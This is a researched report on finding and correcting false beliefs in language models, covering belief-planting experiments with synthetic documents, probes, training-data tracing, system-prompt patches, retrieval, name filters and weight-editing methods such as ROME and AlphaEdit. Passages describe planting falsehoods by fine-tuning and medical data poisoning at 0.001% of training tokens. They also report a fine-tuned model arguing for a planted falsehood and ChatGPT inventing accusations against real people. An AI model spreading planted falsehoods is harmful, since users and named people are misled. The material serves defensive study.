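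The planted facts varied in plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete that repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five were invented but believable events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, and the last five concerned events after it, so no training text contradicted them. This last group is the weakest test, because the model often favoured the false version before anyone planted it. The real events were surprising, so a story without them seemed more likely.

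The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** This knowledge-editing method changes single associations in the weights, for instance the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The model trains on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

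The researchers first measured whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false claims, though it used the egregious ones less. AlphaEdit mostly failed to get the model to use the false claims.

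Prompting and synthetic documents gave different results on the second measure, resistance to challenge. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. The model often gave up claims it had been given in a prompt but kept most of those from synthetic documents, except for some egregious ones. The fine-tuned model sometimes tried to persuade Claude instead. Extra reasoning made little difference, and a Qwen3 model with planted beliefs switched to the opposing view in at most 10% of its reasoning.

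Tests of the same belief can contradict each other. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text stating it. A lab that ran only the second test would have thought the belief was gone.

The variety of the documents mattered too. With the total fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse on the indirect tasks. A company that trains a model on many rewordings of one correction might therefore correct the model's direct answers and little else.

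Sutradhar and Roger used similar tests in 2026, after training a model on thousands of false facts so that it would treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true. This worked far better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to pushback more readily than one fine-tuned on documents about a single fact. The researchers then rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source, and some scores rose. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A company faces the same problem if it uses its test questions to make the fix, so it needs held-out tests, made up of questions about the claim that were not used in the fix.

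### From planting falsehoods to removing them

Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods in a model that had already learned the truth. A company correcting a false belief wants to do the opposite, and the experiments do not show which is easier.

Correcting a false belief may be easier than planting one. Synthetic documents planted a false answer more firmly when the original model had assigned it a higher probability. On most measures, this probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts. A true claim usually fits the rest of what a model has learned, and the model may already have seen it in training, so the study may underestimate how well synthetic documents would work as a correction.

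But the planted falsehoods came from one short round of training. A false belief that arises naturally may come from many kinds of text throughout pre-training, and other learned claims may depend on it. An isolated error that conflicts with well-documented facts is therefore probably easier to correct than the study suggests, and a popular misconception is probably harder.

Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct planted falsehoods. They first trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. A simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. But the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more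 often than with models trained on true statements.

A model could also answer the direct question correctly but make the wrong decision. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. Training models on the true capitals restored the correct fact but not the decisions. The training text used template sentences, and the poor results of paraphrases in Slocum and colleagues' study suggest that more varied corrections might have worked better. Even so, a company that checks only the direct question could declare a repair complete while the model still gives bad advice.

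### Reading the model's internal activity

The third measure of belief depth uses the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers record these numbers for many statements they know to be true or false, and use them to train a simple classifier called a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the coefficients that best separate the true statements from the false ones, then apply the probe to the claim they are investigating.

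If a model asserts a claim that a probe classifies as false, an instruction or a reward may be producing the answer despite what the model learned in pre-training. The company might then only need to remove that instruction or reward to correct the answer. This use of probes is a suggestion and has not been tested on a real false belief.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about which category things such as companies and plants belong to. The probe tended to classify planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. But it did the same for claims given to the model in a prompt, which the model often abandoned when challenged. The probe's classification therefore did not show whether the model would defend a claim.

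In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about believable earlier events. Identifying a planted claim as false also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

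*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. This matters for a recall because a falsehood that spreads is usually plausible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe's results depend on the layer it reads, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. When judging a statement required counting more than two items in a list, probes did no better than chance.

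Probes are also worse at catching errors that a model repeats consistently, which are the ones that matter most here. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors in science questions but 0.79 on consistent ones. Combining it with a probe on a second model, which was given the first model's answers, raised the 0.79 to 0.87. When a model repeats an error consistently, its internal activity apparently looks much like it does for a correct answer.

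Sutradhar and Roger used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which puts into words a model's internal activity partway through its computation. They found that words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model processed a false fact, but seldom when a model fine-tuned on that fact did. A company could count these words before and after a correction. Like a probe, the count needs access to the weights, and it can only support the results of behavioural tests.

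### Tracing the claim to training text

If the tests suggest that the belief is in the model's weights, the company can search its training data for the claim. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can try this with them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and 3.2 billion training documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

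This works well for a distinctive phrase such as "bixonimania". A claim that appears in hundreds of wordings, such as the one about arson arrests, is harder to find. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, because the model may have learned the claim elsewhere.

Influence estimates try to identify the cause. The influence of a training example is the change in the model's answer that would result from removing the example and training again. Measuring it directly would take a complete training run for every example, so researchers approximate it from the finished model:

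influence of example *z* on answer *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L measures how improbable a text is under the model. The gradient ∇L shows how L changes when each weight changes slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, and it corrects for the same small change mattering more for some weights than for others. A large positive result means the model would assign *q* a lower probability if *z* had not been in the training data. For a large model, H is far too big to compute exactly, and methods differ mainly in how they simplify it.

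Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such estimates find the right sentences. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on a set of texts, once with and once without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were included, they checked whether the estimates pointed to them. With the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and at most 26% when the training text was Wikipedia. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one part, for example Paris without France.

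The same experiment suggests that deleting the sentences that state a falsehood may not be enough. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts in the test. The model trained without the linking sentences got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the test was multiple-choice, and the filter could have missed sentences that used unusual names for things. All these results come from very small models, and influence estimates may behave differently in large ones.

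*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on a single type of tracing method can give an incomplete view. A sensible procedure would be to use text search and influence estimates to list suspect training data, then retrain without it. Repeating pre-training for one claim is rarely practical, but a round of fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat. If the falsehood first appeared in that round, retraining directly tests whether the suspect data caused it.

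### How little false text is enough

The false text may be a tiny part of the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so good scores on those tests don't rule out a false belief.

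Even 0.001% of a training set as large as the one OLMoTrace searches would be 46 million tokens, or about 92,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Fine-tuning needs less text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about that length, though implausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents worked about as well if it was repeated during training. Tian and Rizoiu used only 100 passages about the bushfires, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training.

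None of these experiments shows that a few web pages, like those about bixonimania, can plant a belief in a large model during pre-training.

Labelling false text as false may not keep a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each synthetic document saying that someone had put it in training data to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The warnings in the bixonimania papers may have done as little to protect any model trained on them. The papers' invented university may not have mattered either, since in Slocum's experiments it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

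## Can a prompt, a retrieved source or a filter correct the answer?

While a company looks for the source of a false belief, it can often correct the model's answers within hours. It can add the right fact to the system prompt, give the model a document that contains it, or block the false answer with a filter. None of these changes the model's weights, so the falsehood can return wherever the added text or the filter is missing.

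### Facts in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes many of the instructions its apps give to Claude. Those in *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) include several patches for single facts. One line reads, "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States". Another directs people with an eating disorder to a new helpline because the old one, run by the American charity NEDA, "has been permanently disconnected". A third explains that US export controls made Anthropic suspend two newer models in June 2026, and tells Claude not to deny it.

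The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without the line about the president, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president. The error came partly from training data that ended too early and partly from the model's accurate knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

A company can edit a prompt in minutes but may not do so until much later. The export-control notice was in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 by 9 August, when Willison (2026) quoted it. On 2 September, Willison's *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) found only two published prompts for the older Haiku 4.5, the later one from January. The notice appears in Haiku's prompt of 23 October. If the published record is complete, Haiku users waited at least two months after the suspension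 ended for a patch of a few sentences.

A patch also reaches only the products whose system prompt includes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the updates "do not apply to the Claude API". Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so a support app built on Haiku 4.5 could still recommend the disconnected helpline unless its developer adds the correction. In Anthropic's own apps, chats with web search turned on use other versions of the prompt. The company doesn't publish those versions, so outsiders can't check whether they include the same patches.

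To test a patch, the company can ask held-out questions about the target claim with and without the patch, in every version of the product. It should also ask about related facts. After the helpline patch, for example, Claude should still be able to explain what NEDA is.

### Does a model believe its prompt?

Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often Qwen3-8B adopted false facts they put in its prompt. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. After they trained it to trust its prompt, using documents about 100 other false facts, the rate was 65%, and with 10,000 facts it was 86%.

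These percentages understate how well a prompt can correct an answer, because Sutradhar and Roger scored any mention of the prompt as a failure. They wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. In a correction, mentioning the prompt is harmless. Someone who reads "according to information from Anthropic, that helpline has closed" gets the right advice and learns where it came from.

In a separate comparison with 80 false facts, the original model followed the prompt in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing it in only 8%. The gap was wider for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which after training followed the prompt about 90% of the time but did so without citing it in no more than 20% of its answers.

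Even 30% would be a poor result for a correction. But the facts in these tests were false, and many contradicted things the model had learned well. A correction is true and may fit the rest of what the model knows. Wording matters too, since the models acted on false facts more often when the facts were written in a narrative style. Persuasive prompts worked better on the much larger model that Slocum and colleagues tested.

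Even the trained model changed its answer under push-back more readily than fine-tuned models did. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. A company should run this test on a patch because people who have already heard the falsehood may argue for it.

In principle, a company could train a released model to treat a marked part of its prompt as true and then distribute corrections as text. Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool, not something for deployed models. The same training would make the model accept any falsehood that someone put in the marked part.

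### When patches accumulate

The model has to process every patch in every conversation, including the many unrelated to helplines or export controls. Companies also add rules for other reasons. Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gained a long section on song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

A related rule, against drawing copyrighted characters, comes with a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. Claude could likewise repeat an example from a factual patch as stock text in its answers.

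*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models became less likely to follow every instruction as the number of instructions grew, while their success rate on individual instructions changed much less. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 100 instructions only 37% of the time. A factual patch needs the model to follow only one particular instruction, so the drop is less of a concern there.

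Performance can still drop sharply when a prompt contains enough rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 models received between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword in the answer. The strongest models performed steadily up to a point and then declined faster. The experiment did not test factual corrections, so it can't show how many of them a prompt can hold.

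*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. Similarly, Anthropic can add a reminder to the end of the user's message in long conversations.

A company can also remove patches it no longer needs. Anthropic dropped the line about the president from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. Before deleting a patch, the company should test the new model without it, using the original test questions, because newer training data may still contain the falsehood.

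### Giving the model a document

Retrieval can keep the system prompt short by supplying a correction only when a question calls for it. This works if the model accepts a document that contradicts what it learned in training, which current models usually do.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. In one version, each question followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer. In another, the model first answered without the sentence, then was shown it as a new source that disagreed. In a third, with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the provided text might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the answer in the sentence.

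| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. A company that adds a source should also check its instructions to the model, because a general warning to distrust documents could cancel the correction.

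Most of the models were also less likely to change an answer they had already given, especially about well-known subjects. Claude switched on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects but 72% of those about famous ones. Retrieval should therefore run before the model's first answer rather than after the user objects.

Llama was more likely to change its wrong answers than its right ones when the prompt included its earlier answer, which is encouraging for corrections. But many of those wrong answers may have been guesses about obscure films. A popular misconception that appears throughout the training text could be as hard to override with a document as a well-known truth.

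Facts that change over time may be even harder to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to a document is better predicted by whether the fact is changeable or disputed than by how popular it is. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite for stable facts about films and books, using the number of edits to a database entry as a rough measure of change. A company correcting an outdated claim, such as who holds an office, can't assume the high rates in the table will apply.

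The correction also depends on whether the chatbot searches the web, as with ChatGPT's two answers about the capture of Maduro. Anthropic tested this before the 2026 US midterm elections by writing more than 200 questions, each in three versions, and checking whether they triggered a web search.

A test of a retrieval fix should measure separately whether the chatbot searches, whether the search finds the correct page and whether the answer follows the page. If these steps succeed 95%, 90% and 98% of the time, the fix will correct only 84% of the answers. The company should then repeat the questions with search off to see what people without search are still told.

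### When the document is wrong

Jeripity Venkata's sentences were false, so the experiment also shows how easily a bad source can mislead a model. In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a forum joke and a satirical article, and note that the search engine had repeated its sources accurately.

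Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule about whether to trust documents works everywhere. They give a system one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give nothing if it declines to answer. If a share π of the documents is right, the average score of a fixed rule is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. With Qwen3.5, methods that tend to follow the document scored 64 to 72 points per 100 questions with right documents and −57 to −74 with wrong ones. A method that scores 68 and −65 would average about 55 if nine in ten documents were right, but less than 2 if half were.

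One proposed method has the model write down what it knows before it weighs a document. On questions Qwen could answer by itself, it answered correctly only 8% of the time after reading a wrong document, but 67% of the time when it also had its own notes. The system then combines its confidence in each note with an estimate of π for the product.

This method could backfire on a systematic false belief. The system scores a note partly by how many of six attempts produce it, on the grounds that a model states what it knows every time and what it guesses only sometimes. But a model also states a systematic false belief every time, so the system could treat it as knowledge. It might be safer to tell the model to follow pages that the company has checked and to be more sceptical of the open web. The experiments suggest this would work but did not test it.

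Adding a correct page does not remove the false ones, and the model may receive both. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches return contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as web search.

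An agent running GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly with two passages that agreed on the truth, but 3% with two that contradicted each other. The other agents tested also lost more than 30 percentage points. Replies were scored against a reference answer, so some that presented both sides may have been marked down. Even so, a company that publishes a correction should check which other pages its search returns, and exclude or demote those that repeat the falsehood.

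The same researchers also gave agents longer research tasks. The agents tended to notice conflicts early but often failed to follow them up, and some of the more accurate agents gave wrong final answers without mentioning doubt. A tester who reads only the final answer could therefore miss that the agent found the correction and ignored it. Adding an instruction to the system prompt often made agents more open about uncertainty but less accurate.

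### Sending examples with the question

In-context editing puts the corrected fact in the prompt, with examples of how to use it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine three kinds of example in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. COPY examples give the new fact, UPDATE examples give it in answer to a reworded question, and RETAIN examples give related facts that should stay the same. A COPY example could show that bixonimania is an invented disease, and a RETAIN example could show that blepharitis, an inflammation of the eyelids, is real.

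The RETAIN examples are meant to stop a correction from changing neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues trained a small program to choose examples for each question, and rewarded it for changing the target fact while preserving the neighbouring ones. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the edit succeeded on 91% of direct questions and 78% of reworded ones, but the model kept only 63% of the neighbouring facts. With an earlier method, which rewarded only successful edits and tended to discard the RETAIN examples, the model kept 41%.

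An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, but the model might still write something else. The tests used small models, and many of the edits replaced truths with falsehoods, so larger models may do better with true corrections. But a company using this method should test neighbouring facts as thoroughly as the target claim, because an edit that removes a belief in a fake disease could also make the model doubt real ones.

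Like retrieval, in-context editing needs no access to the weights, so application developers can use it through an API. It applies only to products whose developers set it up, and only to questions their software identifies as relevant.

### Blocking the answer

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not write certain names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes how, when a user asked for the name David Mayer, ChatGPT replied, "I'm unable to produce a response", and ended the chat. According to 404 Media, typing one of the blocked names anywhere in a conversation had the same effect.

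ChatGPT had generated serious false accusations against at least two of the people named. One was that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he was the whistleblower. TechSpot reports that another implicated Turley, a law professor, in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, dates the filter to April 2023, after Hood's dispute with OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called that explanation speculation, and Edwards defended it in the comments. OpenAI told reporters that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company soon fixed the error but did not comment on individual cases, according to Deccan Herald. The other names stayed blocked.

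A name filter is quick to add and easy to check, but it blocks true statements too. The filter on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a whistleblower as well as a bribe-taker. The Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database (2024) points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. A filter on "bixonimania" would block the explanation that the disease is a hoax. OpenAI's name filter also did not apply to its API, so other companies' products could still produce the accusations.

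Blocking a sentence does not stop the model from using the belief behind it. With "bixonimania" blocked, a chatbot could still advise someone with sore, pink eyelids who needs a doctor to spend less time on screens. Filters on questions also miss cases. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the arson claim appeared mostly in answers to requests that never mentioned arson. A filter on answers might catch the claim's usual wording but miss a briefing that recommends more police patrols because of the supposed arrests. Similarly, noyb objects that hiding false information does not correct it.

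A company can use a filter to trigger a correction instead of an error message. According to Anthropic's prompt for Haiku, the company may send Claude a reminder or warning when a classifier, a program that sorts messages, flags a user's message. The same mechanism could add a factual correction only when the subject of the false belief comes up.

A prompt can also block one kind of answer until the model has a reliable source. Haiku's prompt forbids Claude to state a child's dose of a medicine from memory. Claude may give the dose only if the user has shared the product's label or a search has found an official copy. Otherwise, it refers the person to a pharmacist or doctor. The rule blocks some correct doses, but it also blocks errors that nobody has found yet, which a filter for one known falsehood can't do.

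To test a filter, the company needs examples of the false claim in many wordings, along with true statements that use the same words. It should report both how many false statements get through and how many true ones the filter blocks. When the falsehood is rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block more harmless answers than false ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers contain the false claim, and a filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop 95 false answers and 999 harmless ones. The company should also include tasks that depend on the claim without stating it, such as advice about sore eyelids, because a filter on wording won't change those answers.

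## Can the fact be edited in the weights?

Knowledge editing puts the correction into the model's weights, so unlike a filter or a line in the system prompt, it also reaches people who use that model through the API or download the new version. The edit takes from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Afterwards the model usually gives the new answer when asked directly about the edited fact, but often fails on questions that depend on that fact.

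### A layer as a lookup table

A language model represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, which it transforms through a series of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward module, which consists mainly of two matrices of weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix as a lookup table. Its input is a key that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and its output is a value that represents what the model has learned about that subject, such as its location in Seattle.

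To find out which layers matter, the researchers ran 1,000 factual sentences through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and recorded its internal activity. They then added noise to the subject's name in each sentence, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring a single spot in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of the effect there came from feed-forward modules.

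Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. It has three steps:

1. **Find the key *k*.** The program places the subject's name after about 50 short random openings and averages the numbers that enter the matrix at the end of the name.
2. **Find the new value *v*.** The program searches for an output that makes the model give the new answer. It also tries to preserve the model's completions of "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes a tower.
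3. **Change the matrix** so that *k* produces *v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. The model currently produces the value Wk for *k*, so v − Wk is the correction needed. The symbol ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, so it turns a column of numbers into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which directions the model's keys usually point in. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction Λ so that W′k equals *v* exactly. Multiplying *k* by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, reduces the change in directions that many other keys share.

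ROME needs a claim with a clear subject. "Bixonimania is an eyelid disease" has a clear subject, but the false claim about arson arrests in Australia is harder to attach to a single name. The edit also works in only one direction, because ROME attaches the new fact to the subject's key. A model that now calls bixonimania a hoax may still fail to mention it when someone asks for examples of invented diseases.

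### A worked example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit causes side effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so each key's value is initially the key itself. The edit should make the key k = (1, 0) produce the value v = (0, 1).

The correction v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Adding Λkᵀ to W gives a matrix W′ with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

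| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The related key's value changes because that key partly points in the same direction as *k*. The value of any key *q* changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which measures this overlap. For (0.6, 0.8) the overlap is 0.6, so the value shifts by (−0.6, 0.6). If the edited key stood for bixonimania and the related key for blepharitis, the edit would also have altered what the model says about blepharitis.

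Overlap between keys can also help, because it carries a correction over to other ways of naming the same subject. An editor has to let the edit reach the keys for those names and keep it away from the keys of neighbouring facts.

### Protecting other facts

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It computes the changes that best balance errors on the new facts against errors on a sample of old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this balance tends to favour the new facts, so damage to the old ones builds up with repeated edits.

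AlphaEdit restricts the change instead. It takes keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and stacks them in a matrix K₀. From these it computes a projection matrix P, which removes the part of any change Δ that would affect those keys. Because ΔPK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every protected key keeps its value.

The worked example shows that protecting one key can change the output for another. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the protected key, and ignore a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep the change small. The edited matrix then has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edited key still produces (0, 1) and the protected key keeps its value, but the unrelated key (0, 1), whose output the first edit didn't change, now produces (0.75, 0.25). Protecting (0, 1) as well would make any edit impossible, since every key in two dimensions is a combination of (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1).

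A real layer has many more dimensions, and the sampled keys have almost no component along some directions. AlphaEdit makes its changes along those directions. The protection is approximate because the components need not be exactly zero, and facts outside the sample may depend on the same directions.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On facts that the edits should have left alone, the model's score fell from 89.5 to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT. Removing one falsehood requires far fewer edits, so the damage should be smaller, but AlphaEdit clearly does not protect all of the model's existing knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models use planted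 claims in related tasks.

Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC has a classifier that decides whether a question concerns an edited fact and, if so, sends it to a second model. GRACE keeps a table of corrections, and WISE has a separate memory. All three depend on recognising which questions concern an edited fact. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) tested GRACE on Llama 2 and found that it left nearly all other answers unchanged but corrected the answers to fewer than 9% of reworded questions.

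Li and colleagues built the selection into the layer. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their method corrected the answers to at least 95.5% of the edited questions and preserved at least 98% of the other answers. But it corrected the answers to only 22 to 47% of rewordings. If a company used it on "What is bixonimania?", the model could still give the false answer to most other phrasings of the question.

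### Why the usual scores flatter

Researchers normally score an edit on three properties, which Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, define roughly as follows:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the new answer when the question has the same meaning but different wording.
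- **Specificity:** it gives the same answers as before to unrelated questions.

These are sensible things to measure, but common ways of measuring them make edits look better than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main problems. Many tests feed the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, even where the model would have written something else. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever comes next. After one edit, a model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. Another began correctly with "April 1st" but went on to say that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

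Yang and colleagues let the models write their own answers and had another model grade them. They edited each model on questions it had originally got wrong, which is closer to correcting a false belief in a deployed model than the common practice of replacing truths with falsehoods. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Here, six methods averaged 38.5% on a chat version of Llama 2, even though each test made only one edit to a fresh copy of the model.

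The methods varied widely around that average. ROME corrected the answers to 58.5% of the questions and a simple form of fine-tuning corrected 61.1%, but GRACE corrected only 1.2%. Some of the failures were correct answers followed by rambling, which a company might be able to stop by other means. With ROME on Llama 3, 78.3% of answers were correct when the test cut them off at the right length, and 55.6% when the model could finish. Even at the higher figure, more than one edit in five would have failed on the question it was supposed to fix.

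The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Pohl and colleagues compared MEMIT with three other ways of adding facts to GPT-J, an older open model. MEMIT came first, with 86.6%, when the score measured only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. It came last, with 31.2%, when the score measured whether each word fragment of the new answer was the model's most probable choice.

Results were much worse with repeated edits. After 1,000 sequential edits in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the average success rate was about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT had rates of 0.2% or less. New edits overwrote earlier ones and damaged unrelated knowledge. This matters little to a company that has one falsehood to remove, but it would rule out these methods as a routine response to user complaints.

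### Edits that change the answer and little else

Even when an edited model reliably gives the new answer, it may have learned only to produce certain words after a certain name. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with negation in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models often still answered "English".

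The study tested nine methods on four sets of facts. With MEMIT and Llama 3, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary questions from one set, but also to 69.4% of the negated questions, where it was wrong. The error rate with negation was 87.0% on a second set but only 6.2% on a third. No method exceeded 8.2% on that third set with Llama 3, so the failure is less universal than the study's abstract suggests. Editing method may not explain all the errors, because each model had received 2,000 edits and small models sometimes mishandle "not" even with facts they learned normally. The results still show that a model can have a high reliability score and give nonsensical answers to negated questions.

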